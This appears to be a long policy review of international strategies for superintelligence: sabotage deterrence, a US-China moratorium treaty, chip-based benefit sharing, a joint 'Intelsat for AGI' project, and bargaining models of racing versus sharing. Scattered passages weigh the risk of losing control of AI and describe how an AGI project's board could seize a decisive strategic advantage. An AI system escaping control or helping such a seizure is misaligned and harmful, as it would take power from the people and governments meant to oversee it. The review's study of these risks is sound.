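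Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a government loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or is stopped by sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that continues risks more than its project. It would have to spend heavily on protection while its rivals increased the pressure, and its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures against it. They add that deterrence would still be useful even if it only slowed the project or steered it away from the riskiest methods.

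MIRI's Abecassis raises a similar doubt with a different argument. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must have the capability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the deterred state must respond to incentives.

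Abecassis thinks MAIM fails several of these conditions. Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, because developers can return to a saved version of their model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games about AI that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly, though he admits the sample is small. A delay matters little compared with a chance at world dominance, so to deter a determined government, a rival might have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which makes war more likely. He does allow that the threat of sabotage might still deter cautious leaders if they thought the sabotage would probably succeed.

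Remote data centres and limited attacks make sabotage less dangerous, but they also weaken the threat. A government that believes the future of the world is at stake may not be deterred by sabotage mild enough to carry out safely.

### Seeing the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja give the intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems autonomously design their successors, as an example of a red line. Abecassis objects that this red line comes very late, and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Progress since then has fitted his description. The speed-up that Amodei reported in September 2026 still involved people, and it would be hard to say when any laboratory crossed a line.

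Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. The example is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could begin in a data centre without any change visible from outside.

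In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may misjudge their rivals' progress towards superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, which are harder to observe, may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. It might equally miss a real breakthrough. Because missing one could be fatal, a nervous government would lean towards attacking, and its rival, knowing this, would be tempted to attack first. Closer spying might not calm either side, because a spy with enough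 access to judge a rival's progress could also steal its work.

A false alarm this year shows how bad intelligence can prompt a military response. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that, in the spring, an American special operations analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Sailors can board a ship to inspect its cargo, but a government would have no comparably simple way to check what a rival's AI could do.

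Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, and they expect deterrence to improve visibility. Governments that fear sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections, which would make later mistaken attacks less likely. Abecassis calls an earlier version of this argument circular because a state must be able to monitor a red line before it can credibly threaten to enforce it, but the plan relies on that threat to make monitoring possible. Barnett and Scher are more hopeful because states can deliberately increase both visibility and their capacity for sabotage.

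Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can see these more easily, and enforcement would begin long before anyone was close to superintelligence. This earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also restrict a lot of ordinary business, so governments would probably have to negotiate it, and deterrence would start to resemble a treaty.

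Two of the RAND critics have instead proposed making AI projects harder to attack, rather than keeping them vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI, and that each disperse and defend its own systems and try not to fall far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over any attempt to restrict the pace of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to deterrence, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

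The choice between vulnerability and resilience depends largely on how suddenly power could shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no country gets far enough ahead to disarm another. If he is right, resilience may be enough. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into dominance, a state would have most reason to fear a rival project that was well defended.

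### What deterrence assumes about value

For MAIM to hold, each power must prefer a secure part of the future to a gamble on all of it. Suppose a state values full control at 100 and would keep half through restraint. If it bids for dominance, it has a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance that sabotage leaves it with two fifths. A state that values control in proportion to its share would bid, because the gamble is worth 52 to it and restraint is worth 50. A state that values half at 90 and two fifths at 85 would refrain, because the gamble is worth 88 to it and restraint is worth 90. If sabotage only made the bid fail and left the state with its half, both would gamble. This example puts numbers on the objection of Rehman and colleagues.

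The state making the threat must also dislike its rival's victory enough to risk war. Suppose it values a secure half at 90, war at 0 and a future run by its rival at 30, and that the rival will win unless it acts. If sabotage were certain to stop the project, the state should accept up to a two-in-three risk of war. If it valued the rival's future at 80, it should accept a risk of no more than one in nine. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to show how much danger people may accept to avoid defeat. The same attitude that makes a threat of sabotage believable could lead a government to keep racing despite a serious risk of losing control of its AI.

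Deterrence can work even if the two powers always despise each other's ideals, provided that each would rather live in a divided world than gamble on dominance. A convergence of values could even weaken deterrence, because a government with less to fear from its rival's victory would have less reason to risk war to prevent it.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. In a later essay, Delaney weighs this loss against safety. He compares a successful slowdown, which gives more time to make AI safe but means sharing the future with China, with an unopposed American race, which leads to a future dominated by the United States. He values each by multiplying the chance of making AI safe by the value of the future that would follow. If half the future is worth half as much as all of it, the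 extra time must double the chance of safety to justify sharing. If half is worth 90% as much, raising the chance from 60% to 67% is enough. The danger that sabotage starts a nuclear war would raise both thresholds.

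## The case for shared control and agreed limits

Deterrence does not settle who may eventually build superintelligence or whom it would serve. Several proposals would settle at least part of this by agreement. Some would stop every country from building it, others would reward countries for staying out of the race, and the most ambitious would have governments build AGI together. They differ in how much control they leave to the United States and how much they offer China.

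### A moratorium run by two governments

Proposals to halt frontier AI usually work by limiting computing power. Andrea Miotti helped draft one such proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed institutions to run a halt.

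The draft, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would put an Executive Council in charge. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and perhaps permanently, and it would act only when both agreed. A technical body under the Council would track chips, inspect data centres and update the limits. Other countries could join, but a country such as India or France would then be accepting rules that only the United States and China could change.

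The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is less than a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4, the first of about 30 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone who owned more than about 16 top-end AI chips (roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has) would have to move them to monitored facilities. Signatories would also restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods, because these could allow someone to build a dangerous system below the cap. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

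A state could withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate while the other states made sure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, so that leaving would not give it a head start.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Superintelligence would have no substitute either. MIRI's researchers would answer, like Tegmark, that its owner would probably lose control of it. But a government that disagreed would see a halt as giving up the greatest military advantage in history.

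### Technology in exchange for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got help with civilian nuclear power. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, partly because of the treaty and partly because of American security guarantees. Emery‑Xu and colleagues regard this kind of regime, combined with norms about use, as the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology that has a strong precedent.

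*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the bargain to AI. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep advanced chips away from countries that refused to join. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the chip controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) details the chip controls. An international agency would set safeguards and check them, and only countries that complied could import the best chips in quantity. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would hold most of the power because they dominate the supply chain. A country could not easily stockpile chips and then cheat, because chips go out of date within a few years.

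Members would also have to choose what to share. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. O'Keefe warns that a country might defect after receiving chips or model weights and keep them. Online access and a share of profits are safer for the giver because the giver can cut them off, but this also makes them worth less to a recipient that doubts the giver's good faith.

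Belfield accepts that critics could call his agreement an unfair division between countries allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not, a complaint often made about the NPT. He also expects China to see it as hostile. He replies that American export controls already deny China the best chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. China would still have to accept safeguards written largely by its competitors.

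A leader might also stop sharing once it no longer needed to. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) mathematically models when such a bargain enforces itself. In the model, one country is ahead of another in AI research, and their discoveries sometimes cause accidents that hurt both. If the leader paid the laggard to stop, it would end the payments once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to resume the race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the money. Sharing knowledge works better because the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race.

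When the stakes are high, such a deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of the model's examples, a leader two discoveries ahead can make a deal. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three ahead, the leader prefers not to share. Even when the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and from then on the laggard is worse off for having lost. China would be giving up the chance to get there first in exchange for years of useful technology, and Salib's objection that it will not agree to come permanently second applies fully here.

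The nuclear analogy has other weaknesses. O'Keefe notes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so controlling them interferes with far more ordinary business. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications.

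### A joint project, and a convention

William MacAskill tentatively proposes that governments build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run satellite communications. He has stopped working on the plan, but few other plans for joint control are as concrete.

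The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and its eight founding partners would hold 15% between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan reserves another 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning mainly those that have stopped training frontier models on their own. Other governments and large companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

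Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values the AI should follow and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one. Without the founders' consent requirement, the United States could make even major decisions alone if companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' votes counted, because it would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, slightly over two-thirds.

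MacAskill also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover of the project. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and the model weights would stay encrypted in pieces that two-thirds of the founders would have to combine. In return, the United States would share the enormous cost, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Its partners could also press it to join, for example by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips.

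Intelsat is an encouraging precedent up to a point, because a dominant state gave up its majority on schedule. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and needed partners holding another 12.5% for important decisions. It had agreed to renegotiate these terms later, and the new agreements capped its share at 40%. But superintelligence might give a state the power to ignore everyone else, which satellites did not give the United States. The Soviet Union also was not a member of Intelsat and set up a small rival system.

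China could join the AGI project as an ordinary member, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier. Even if China bought the entire 23%, the United States and the other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just enough to overrule it. If China stayed outside but in good standing, it would get a little under 1% of the equity, assuming every other country also qualified. Half of the reserved 10% is split equally among countries and half by population, and China has about 17% of the world's people. It would also get cheap access to some models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. The plan divides power among allies, but to China it would look much like Amodei's entente, except that China would receive a share of the returns.

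MacAskill has also proposed a convention to govern the intelligence explosion, a period when AI would bring decades of technological change in months or a few years. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises the idea. Once a panel of experts judged that AI had crossed a threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates, who would discuss limits on AI as well as claims to resources in space, new weapons and the rights of digital minds. He expects the United States would probably still have the final say.

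The threshold has to come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and early enough for other countries' threats to be credible. MacAskill considers the objection that the resulting treaties would be ineffective because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might still keep its word, or that the treaties could include a means of enforcement, such as putting further AI development under international control. The second reply is stronger, but it makes the convention a route to the joint project.

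The proposals ask very different things of the two main rivals:

| Proposal | Who decides | What the United States gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The United States and China, each with a veto | The use of its lead, and privacy in its data centres | The chance to overtake, and privacy in its data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Mainly the countries that make advanced chips | Some freedom to regulate its own AI companies as it likes | The freedom to train frontier models without outside checks |
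| Convention | Mainly the United States, with advice from others | A month of its lead | A month of frontier development, if it wants to attend |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States, with its partners' consent on major decisions | Sole control over what the AI is for | An independent frontier programme |

### How a joint project could become a world government

A project that several governments control could still end up ruling everyone else, as MacAskill and Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). AGI would have to follow someone's instructions, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion occurred, the board's systems might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm every other state without bloodshed. The board would then have a decisive strategic advantage, and could choose whether to hand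 power back to national governments. MacAskill and Hadshar do not predict this outcome, which depends on how fast and how concentrated the explosion is, but they think it likely enough to plan for.

A coalition may be more likely than a single country to reach this position, because it would have greater military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer strong states outside to oppose it. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want its charter to be temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty would expire within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. They also want fixed voting weights, because after AGI a country could multiply its population with digital citizens and outvote the rest. Countries outside the project would get substantial benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the model weights or bomb the data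 centres.

Their main safeguard is having several governments in charge. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of the same note on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to rule autocratically. If four leaders would have to conspire to seize the project, the chance that all four would want to do so is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600.

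This holds only if the four chances are independent, and they may not be, since a war or a panic about security could push allied leaders in the same direction. The number of leaders who must agree also matters, and under Intelsat for AGI the United States alone could decide everything not on the list of major decisions. An American president might do a lot with a majority on procurement, staffing and security before anyone called a vote on the AI's values. The plan therefore depends on the kill switches and divided weights, but MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only if that is technically feasible.

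### Who should hold the power

Critics can object that a joint project creates the monopoly they fear. MacAskill accepts much of this, and lists abuse of power and slower innovation among the project's disadvantages compared with well-regulated private companies. But he and Hadshar argue that a government would probably seize a private AGI project anyway once it saw what was at stake, and would do so hastily and without allies. If they are right, the alternative to a joint monopoly is a national one, and the joint one is safer. If several companies could instead keep pace with one another under effective regulation, a joint project would concentrate power that might have stayed dispersed.

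Another worry is that shared control gives authoritarian governments a veto, as MIRI's moratorium openly does. How much harm this does depends on what the veto covers. Under the moratorium, China could refuse to let training resume, but this would only prolong a halt that the United States had already judged better than racing, and the United States could respond by giving notice to withdraw. In a joint project to build superintelligence, China's veto would extend to the system's values, and a deadlock could leave the system without agreed instructions. The veto does weaken inspections under the moratorium. The Council must approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so either power could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run independent checks with their own intelligence services.

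MacAskill and Hadshar would avoid the problem by leaving formal power with a coalition of democracies. They doubt the United States would ever accept a global body, and think pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the eight countries they consider likely coalition members. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill argues that stopping autocracies from dominating the world after AGI would keep humanity's options open.

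However, MacAskill acknowledges that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. Excluding China could lead to a race or a war, which a settlement is supposed to prevent. A coalition seems better suited to hold power if China would accept the benefits and stay out of the race. If China would instead fight or race to build AGI, a clumsier arrangement that included it might be safer, even if it made somewhat worse decisions.

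### What these proposals assume about value

The moratorium assumes the least about value. As with deterrence, the two powers need not share any ideals, as long as each prefers the present world to gambling on superintelligence.

Benefit-sharing assumes that each side can get much of what it wants from a share of the gains. If AI eventually made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1% of it would be ten times the world's entire output today. A Chinese government that mainly wanted prosperity and safety from attack might get nearly everything it cared about from such a share, provided it trusted the promises about sovereignty, but one that wanted to shape how the rest of the world lived would get almost none of what it wanted.

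The case for a joint project also rests on the belief that wide participation improves the goals that shape the future. MacAskill and Hadshar want decision-makers with diverse moral views who can compromise, because a diverse group is more likely to include some thoughtful people. They argue that most of this diversity comes from avoiding a single ruler. Representing a hundred million people rather than one is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive adds only about one more. But citizens of rich democracies probably resemble one another more than they resemble the billions left out, so that last step may add more diversity than its size suggests. A defender of the argument could answer that giving China's government a vote would add the views of the Communist Party's leaders rather than those of 1.4 billion people.

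If values converged, it would matter less who takes part. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* suggests that even a project that started with only American values might come to give weight to Chinese ones, if its AI acted on what people would want after reflection. That is less likely under a cruder procedure, such as a vote on present preferences. A board voting on an AI's values is closer to the cruder procedure. Under Intelsat for AGI, the people left out would therefore depend on the board to widen its membership when the first charter expired.

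## How diminishing returns to control decide between a gamble and a split

Diminishing returns to control make a secure half of the future look better than a gamble on all of it. How much better depends on how fast returns diminish, the odds of winning, the risk of catastrophe and what the rival would do with its half.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a state that races wins everything with probability p and otherwise loses everything to its rival. Its own control of the future scores 1, extinction scores 0, and a future run by the rival scores v. Racing also carries a probability c_R of a catastrophe that scores 0, such as losing control of AI. The expected value of racing is

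(1 − c_R) × [p + (1 − p)v]

A deal gives the state a share s, leaves the rest to the rival, and has its own probability of catastrophe, c_D. If value is linear, the state's part is worth s and the rival's part is worth (1 − s)v, so the expected value of the deal is

(1 − c_D) × [s + (1 − s)v]

When the two risks are equal, racing beats the deal by an amount proportional to (p − s)(1 − v). A linear state should therefore race if its chance of winning exceeds the share it could get by agreement. As long as it prefers its own rule to the rival's, v affects how much is at stake but not which option is better. This is because the rival also rules part of the world under a deal, and a linear state objects to that part in proportion to its size. Fear of the rival's rule, a standard reason to race, therefore doesn't determine the choice in this case.

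With diminishing returns to control, half the future is worth more than half of what a state would gain by moving from total defeat to total victory. If value rises with the square root of control, half the future gives the state about 71% of that gain, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. If value is bounded and 1% of resources is enough to reach the maximum, half gives it the whole gain. When deciding whether to gamble or accept a split, the state should therefore compare its chance of winning with the fraction of the gain the split would provide, rather than with its share of control.

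The table shows the results for a state that has a 60% chance of winning a race and could get half by agreement. Racing has the same value for every curve because a race ends in all or nothing.

| Assumptions | Race | Deal, linear | Deal, square root | Deal, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe, v = 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Catastrophe 20% in a race and 10% under a deal, v = 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
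| Same risks, v = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.675 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The linear state races in the first two cases and settles in the third. With these risks, it switches from racing to settling when v passes about 0.23. A more tolerable rival makes survival worth more whoever ends up in charge, which favors the deal because it offers the better chance of survival. If the state were indifferent between its own rule and the rival's, only the chance of survival would matter, and it would be choosing between 0.8 and 0.9.

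*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race in which defeat by a rival is as bad as catastrophe, which amounts to setting v at 0. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. It also notes that a more realistic score for defeat could make breaking an agreement more tempting, especially when catastrophe is unlikely. That is true if a higher v makes only the race more attractive. But if the agreement leaves the rival in charge of half the world, a higher v makes the agreement more attractive too.

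### Shares that both sides would accept

A state that turns down half might still accept more than half. In the second case in the table, the linear state should take any share above 53.3%, because 90% of 0.533 is 0.48, which is what the race is worth to it. If its rival is also linear and dreads defeat as much, the rival should accept any share above 35.6%, since it has a 40% chance of winning. Both would therefore gain from a 55–45 split. The two minimum shares add up to about 89%, and the remaining 11% exists only because the deal is safer than the race. If the risks were equal, the two states would insist on 60% and 40%, and neither would gain by agreeing.

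Two square-root states have much more room. If their chances of winning are 60% and 40%, they would accept 36% and 16%, which leaves almost half the total to bargain over. Diminishing returns also make agreement possible between overconfident governments. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, two linear states each demand 70% and no deal is possible, but two square-root states each demand 49%, and those demands fit within the total with 2% to spare.

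An easily satisfied state bargains from a weak position. If its rival knows it would settle for a 1% share, the rival may offer little more, so governments have a reason to exaggerate how much they want.

Returns to control can also increase, so that each extra share is worth more than the last. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* calls agents with such preferences convex and explains that they would be hard to bargain with because they will accept a large risk of ruin for a small chance of having more. If value rose with the square of control, half the future would be worth only a quarter of the whole, and a state should race rather than accept an even split whenever its chance of winning was above 25%. A leader who cared mainly about having no equal might think this way. According to the essay, diminishing returns are more common because agents usually spend resources on the most valuable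 projects first.

### The United States and China behind a veil

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner would control 10,000 and the loser would fall to 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. On that scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and one unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as many, and both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than 100.

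Agreement is possible even when the odds are lopsided. Both countries would accept an equal split as long as the American chance of winning was between about 8% and 92%. The surplus left after giving each side its minimum falls from 98% of the total at even odds to 60% when the American chance is 90%. At 99%, the surplus is under 9%, and the United States would demand at least 91% of the total.

Forethought also argues that the two countries should agree early, because the expected surplus shrinks as they learn more. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will either raise the American chance to 90% or lower it to 10%, with equal probability. The surplus is 9,800 units today and will be 6,016 next year either way. The laggard has the stronger reason to hurry. The leader might prefer to wait, but the laggard can offer it a larger share for agreeing now and still be better off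 than if they waited, because agreeing now preserves more of the surplus.

The example assumes that both governments dislike risk, that both expect one of them to win decisively if they make no deal, and that they agree on the odds. The third assumption matters least. If each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would insist on about 630 units, and both demands would still fit easily within the 10,000. The first assumption is essential, because two powers that valued resources linearly and faced equal risks would gain nothing from a deal. The size of the prize matters too. If the winner gained only the 20 units that the two countries hold today, and the loser still fell to 1, the United States would reject an equal split once its chance of winning passed 77%. Much of the case for sharing therefore depends on assuming that AI multiplies resources five-hundredfold and that the loser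 gets none of the increase.

Forethought's main practical doubt is whether the deal could be enforced. A country that became confident it could take nearly everything would have a strong reason to break the deal, and sanctions or a bad reputation would hardly deter it. One remedy is for the two powers to grow in step, so that no single violation could be decisive and each could punish small ones. They might also install AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their own makers, or jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter cheating. These methods are untested, and a rival could have trouble confirming that they worked as promised. Forethought is fairly unsure whether such a deal is possible, but more hopeful than not.

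A deal made before people understand what they are trading could also be a mistake. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most citizens, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with share markets, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A government might similarly sign away most of the resources in space because it could not yet imagine a use for them. The two powers could limit such mistakes by dividing only the resources they expect to use within about 20 years and negotiating over the rest later. But whichever power was stronger by then could demand better terms, so both would have a reason to race to become the stronger one.

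Some readers who replied to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, preferred other deals to dividing resources. One favoured a moratorium, and another favoured a joint superintelligence designed to pursue what is good, so that nobody would have to police a division.

### Whether abundance weakens the motive to fight

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made an older argument for sharing that also relies on enormous growth. In economics, one outcome is Pareto-preferred to another if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. Drexler (2018) used "Paretotopia" to describe futures in which everyone is much better off than today. He argued that a government expecting such a future should worry less about exactly how the gains are divided.

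Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* compares moderate growth with a thousandfold increase. Suppose two powers each hold half of today's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one power takes 90% of it, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, even the power left with 10% has 200 times what it had. The temptation to grab the larger share also shrinks. If value grows logarithmically with resources, taking 90% instead of half makes the first power's gain almost two and a half times as large under moderate growth, but less than 9% larger under thousandfold growth. Since trying to grab the larger share could start a conflict that destroys everything, Drexler concludes that a government would do better to aim for a division the others consider reasonably fair.

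These figures make the argument look stronger than it is. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in value between having 90% of the total and having half of it is the same whatever the total is. It looks small after thousandfold growth only because it is compared with the huge gain that both sides receive anyway. Suppose a state can have half by agreement or compete for 90%, and would end up with 10% if it lost. It should settle unless its chance of winning exceeds about 73%, whether the world has grown by 50% or a thousandfold.

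Growth strengthens the case for sharing if the loser would get none of it, as in Forethought's example, or if fighting could destroy it. Growth also strengthens the case if returns diminish faster than a logarithm implies, and Drexler's essay gives a reason to think they do. If value is logarithmic, a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year is worth as much as one from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would care far more about the first.

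Some things governments want do not become abundant. Drexler accepts that the desire for status can limit agreement, though he thinks high absolute living standards would ease this. He sees the desire for power over others as a more serious problem. Security may be harder still, because a power with 90% of the world's resources might be able to seize the last 10%, which would make the smaller share worth little however large it is in absolute terms. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* responds that defences could keep unequal holdings safe, but it defers the explanation.

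### Which moral views have diminishing returns

Governments may also care about what is good for the world, and moral views differ on how the value of a future grows with resources. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, measures a future's value by finding an equally good gamble. A future scores 0.6 if it is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Because gambles define this scale, the curve of value against resources describes how willing a moral view is to gamble with those resources.

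Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard linear view. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is also better than a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. Conclusions like this lead some philosophers to think value must have a ceiling.

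A ceiling does not always produce diminishing returns in practice. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, everything humanity could do makes only a tiny difference to the total. A short enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so on such a view value rises almost linearly with humanity's resources. Returns diminish noticeably only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views of this kind have serious problems.

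They also set aside moral views on which value grows without limit but ever more slowly, considering these less plausible than bounded views. The logarithm in the US-China example grows this way, so the example is better read as a description of what governments might want than as a claim about what is good.

MacAskill has since developed his own bounded view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which is still a draft. It holds that value depends on variety as well as amount. The first instances of a wonderful kind of experience add a lot, but near-copies add less and less once there are many of them. Value has a ceiling because each kind of experience can contribute only so much, but it is roughly linear until near-copies become numerous. On this view, half the future would be nearly as good as all of it only if half the resources could produce most of the kinds of experience worth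 having.

### Why a narrow target is a separate matter

Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that a near-best future is a narrow target, meaning that few ways of using resources would achieve most of the possible value. This claim concerns how resources are used, while curvature concerns how many are needed. Forethought's *Better Futures* series compares the problem to an expedition looking for an island. A small island is harder to find, but the crew can improve its chances by sending out several boats.

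Whether it is better to split control between two powers or give it all to one depends on how quickly returns to extra resources diminish. Suppose each power has an independent 20% chance of using its resources superbly, and otherwise achieves almost nothing of value. If one power controls everything, there is a 20% chance of an excellent future. If value is proportional to resources, a split is equally good on average, because each power has the same chance of success with half the resources. But if half the resources are enough to achieve the most value possible, only one power needs to succeed, and the chance of an excellent future rises to 36%.

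On other bounded views, some of which count good and bad things separately and cap the good, a split makes things worse. *No Easy Eutopia* calculates that on one such view, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose more than half its potential value if a single star system's worth of it were bad. If avoiding such a loss required both powers to use their resources superbly, the chance of avoiding it would be only 4%, and a single ruler would offer better odds. A narrow target therefore does not by itself favour either dominance or sharing.

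A government unsure which moral view is right might try to average them, but the result depends on how it puts the views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options under three versions of utilitarianism, one in which value is unbounded and two in which it has a ceiling. The cautious option offers a 90% chance of an ordinary utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. One way of setting the scale strongly favours the cautious option, another makes the two nearly equal, and a third strongly favours the ambitious one. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the unbounded view should carry more weight when every option is better than extinction. That would push a morally cautious government towards linear value, although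 caution usually suggests the opposite.

### Whose curvature counts

Most citizens probably have steeply diminishing returns to wealth, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) extend this to power in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They suggest that most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. As long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, such people should want a kind of insurance that spreads both the gains and the power.

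Many of the things people want would also become cheap. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it could pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everybody abroad an excellent life. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity, and apply it to any value that a small amount of resources can satisfy and that nobody strongly objects to. Animal welfare could be one such value, since even a planner who cared about it only slightly would protect it if doing so took almost no resources.

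This makes defeat less frightening for citizens whose wants are easily satisfied, provided the winner is at least slightly generous. They would still lose their say in how they are governed, and no income can make up for that.

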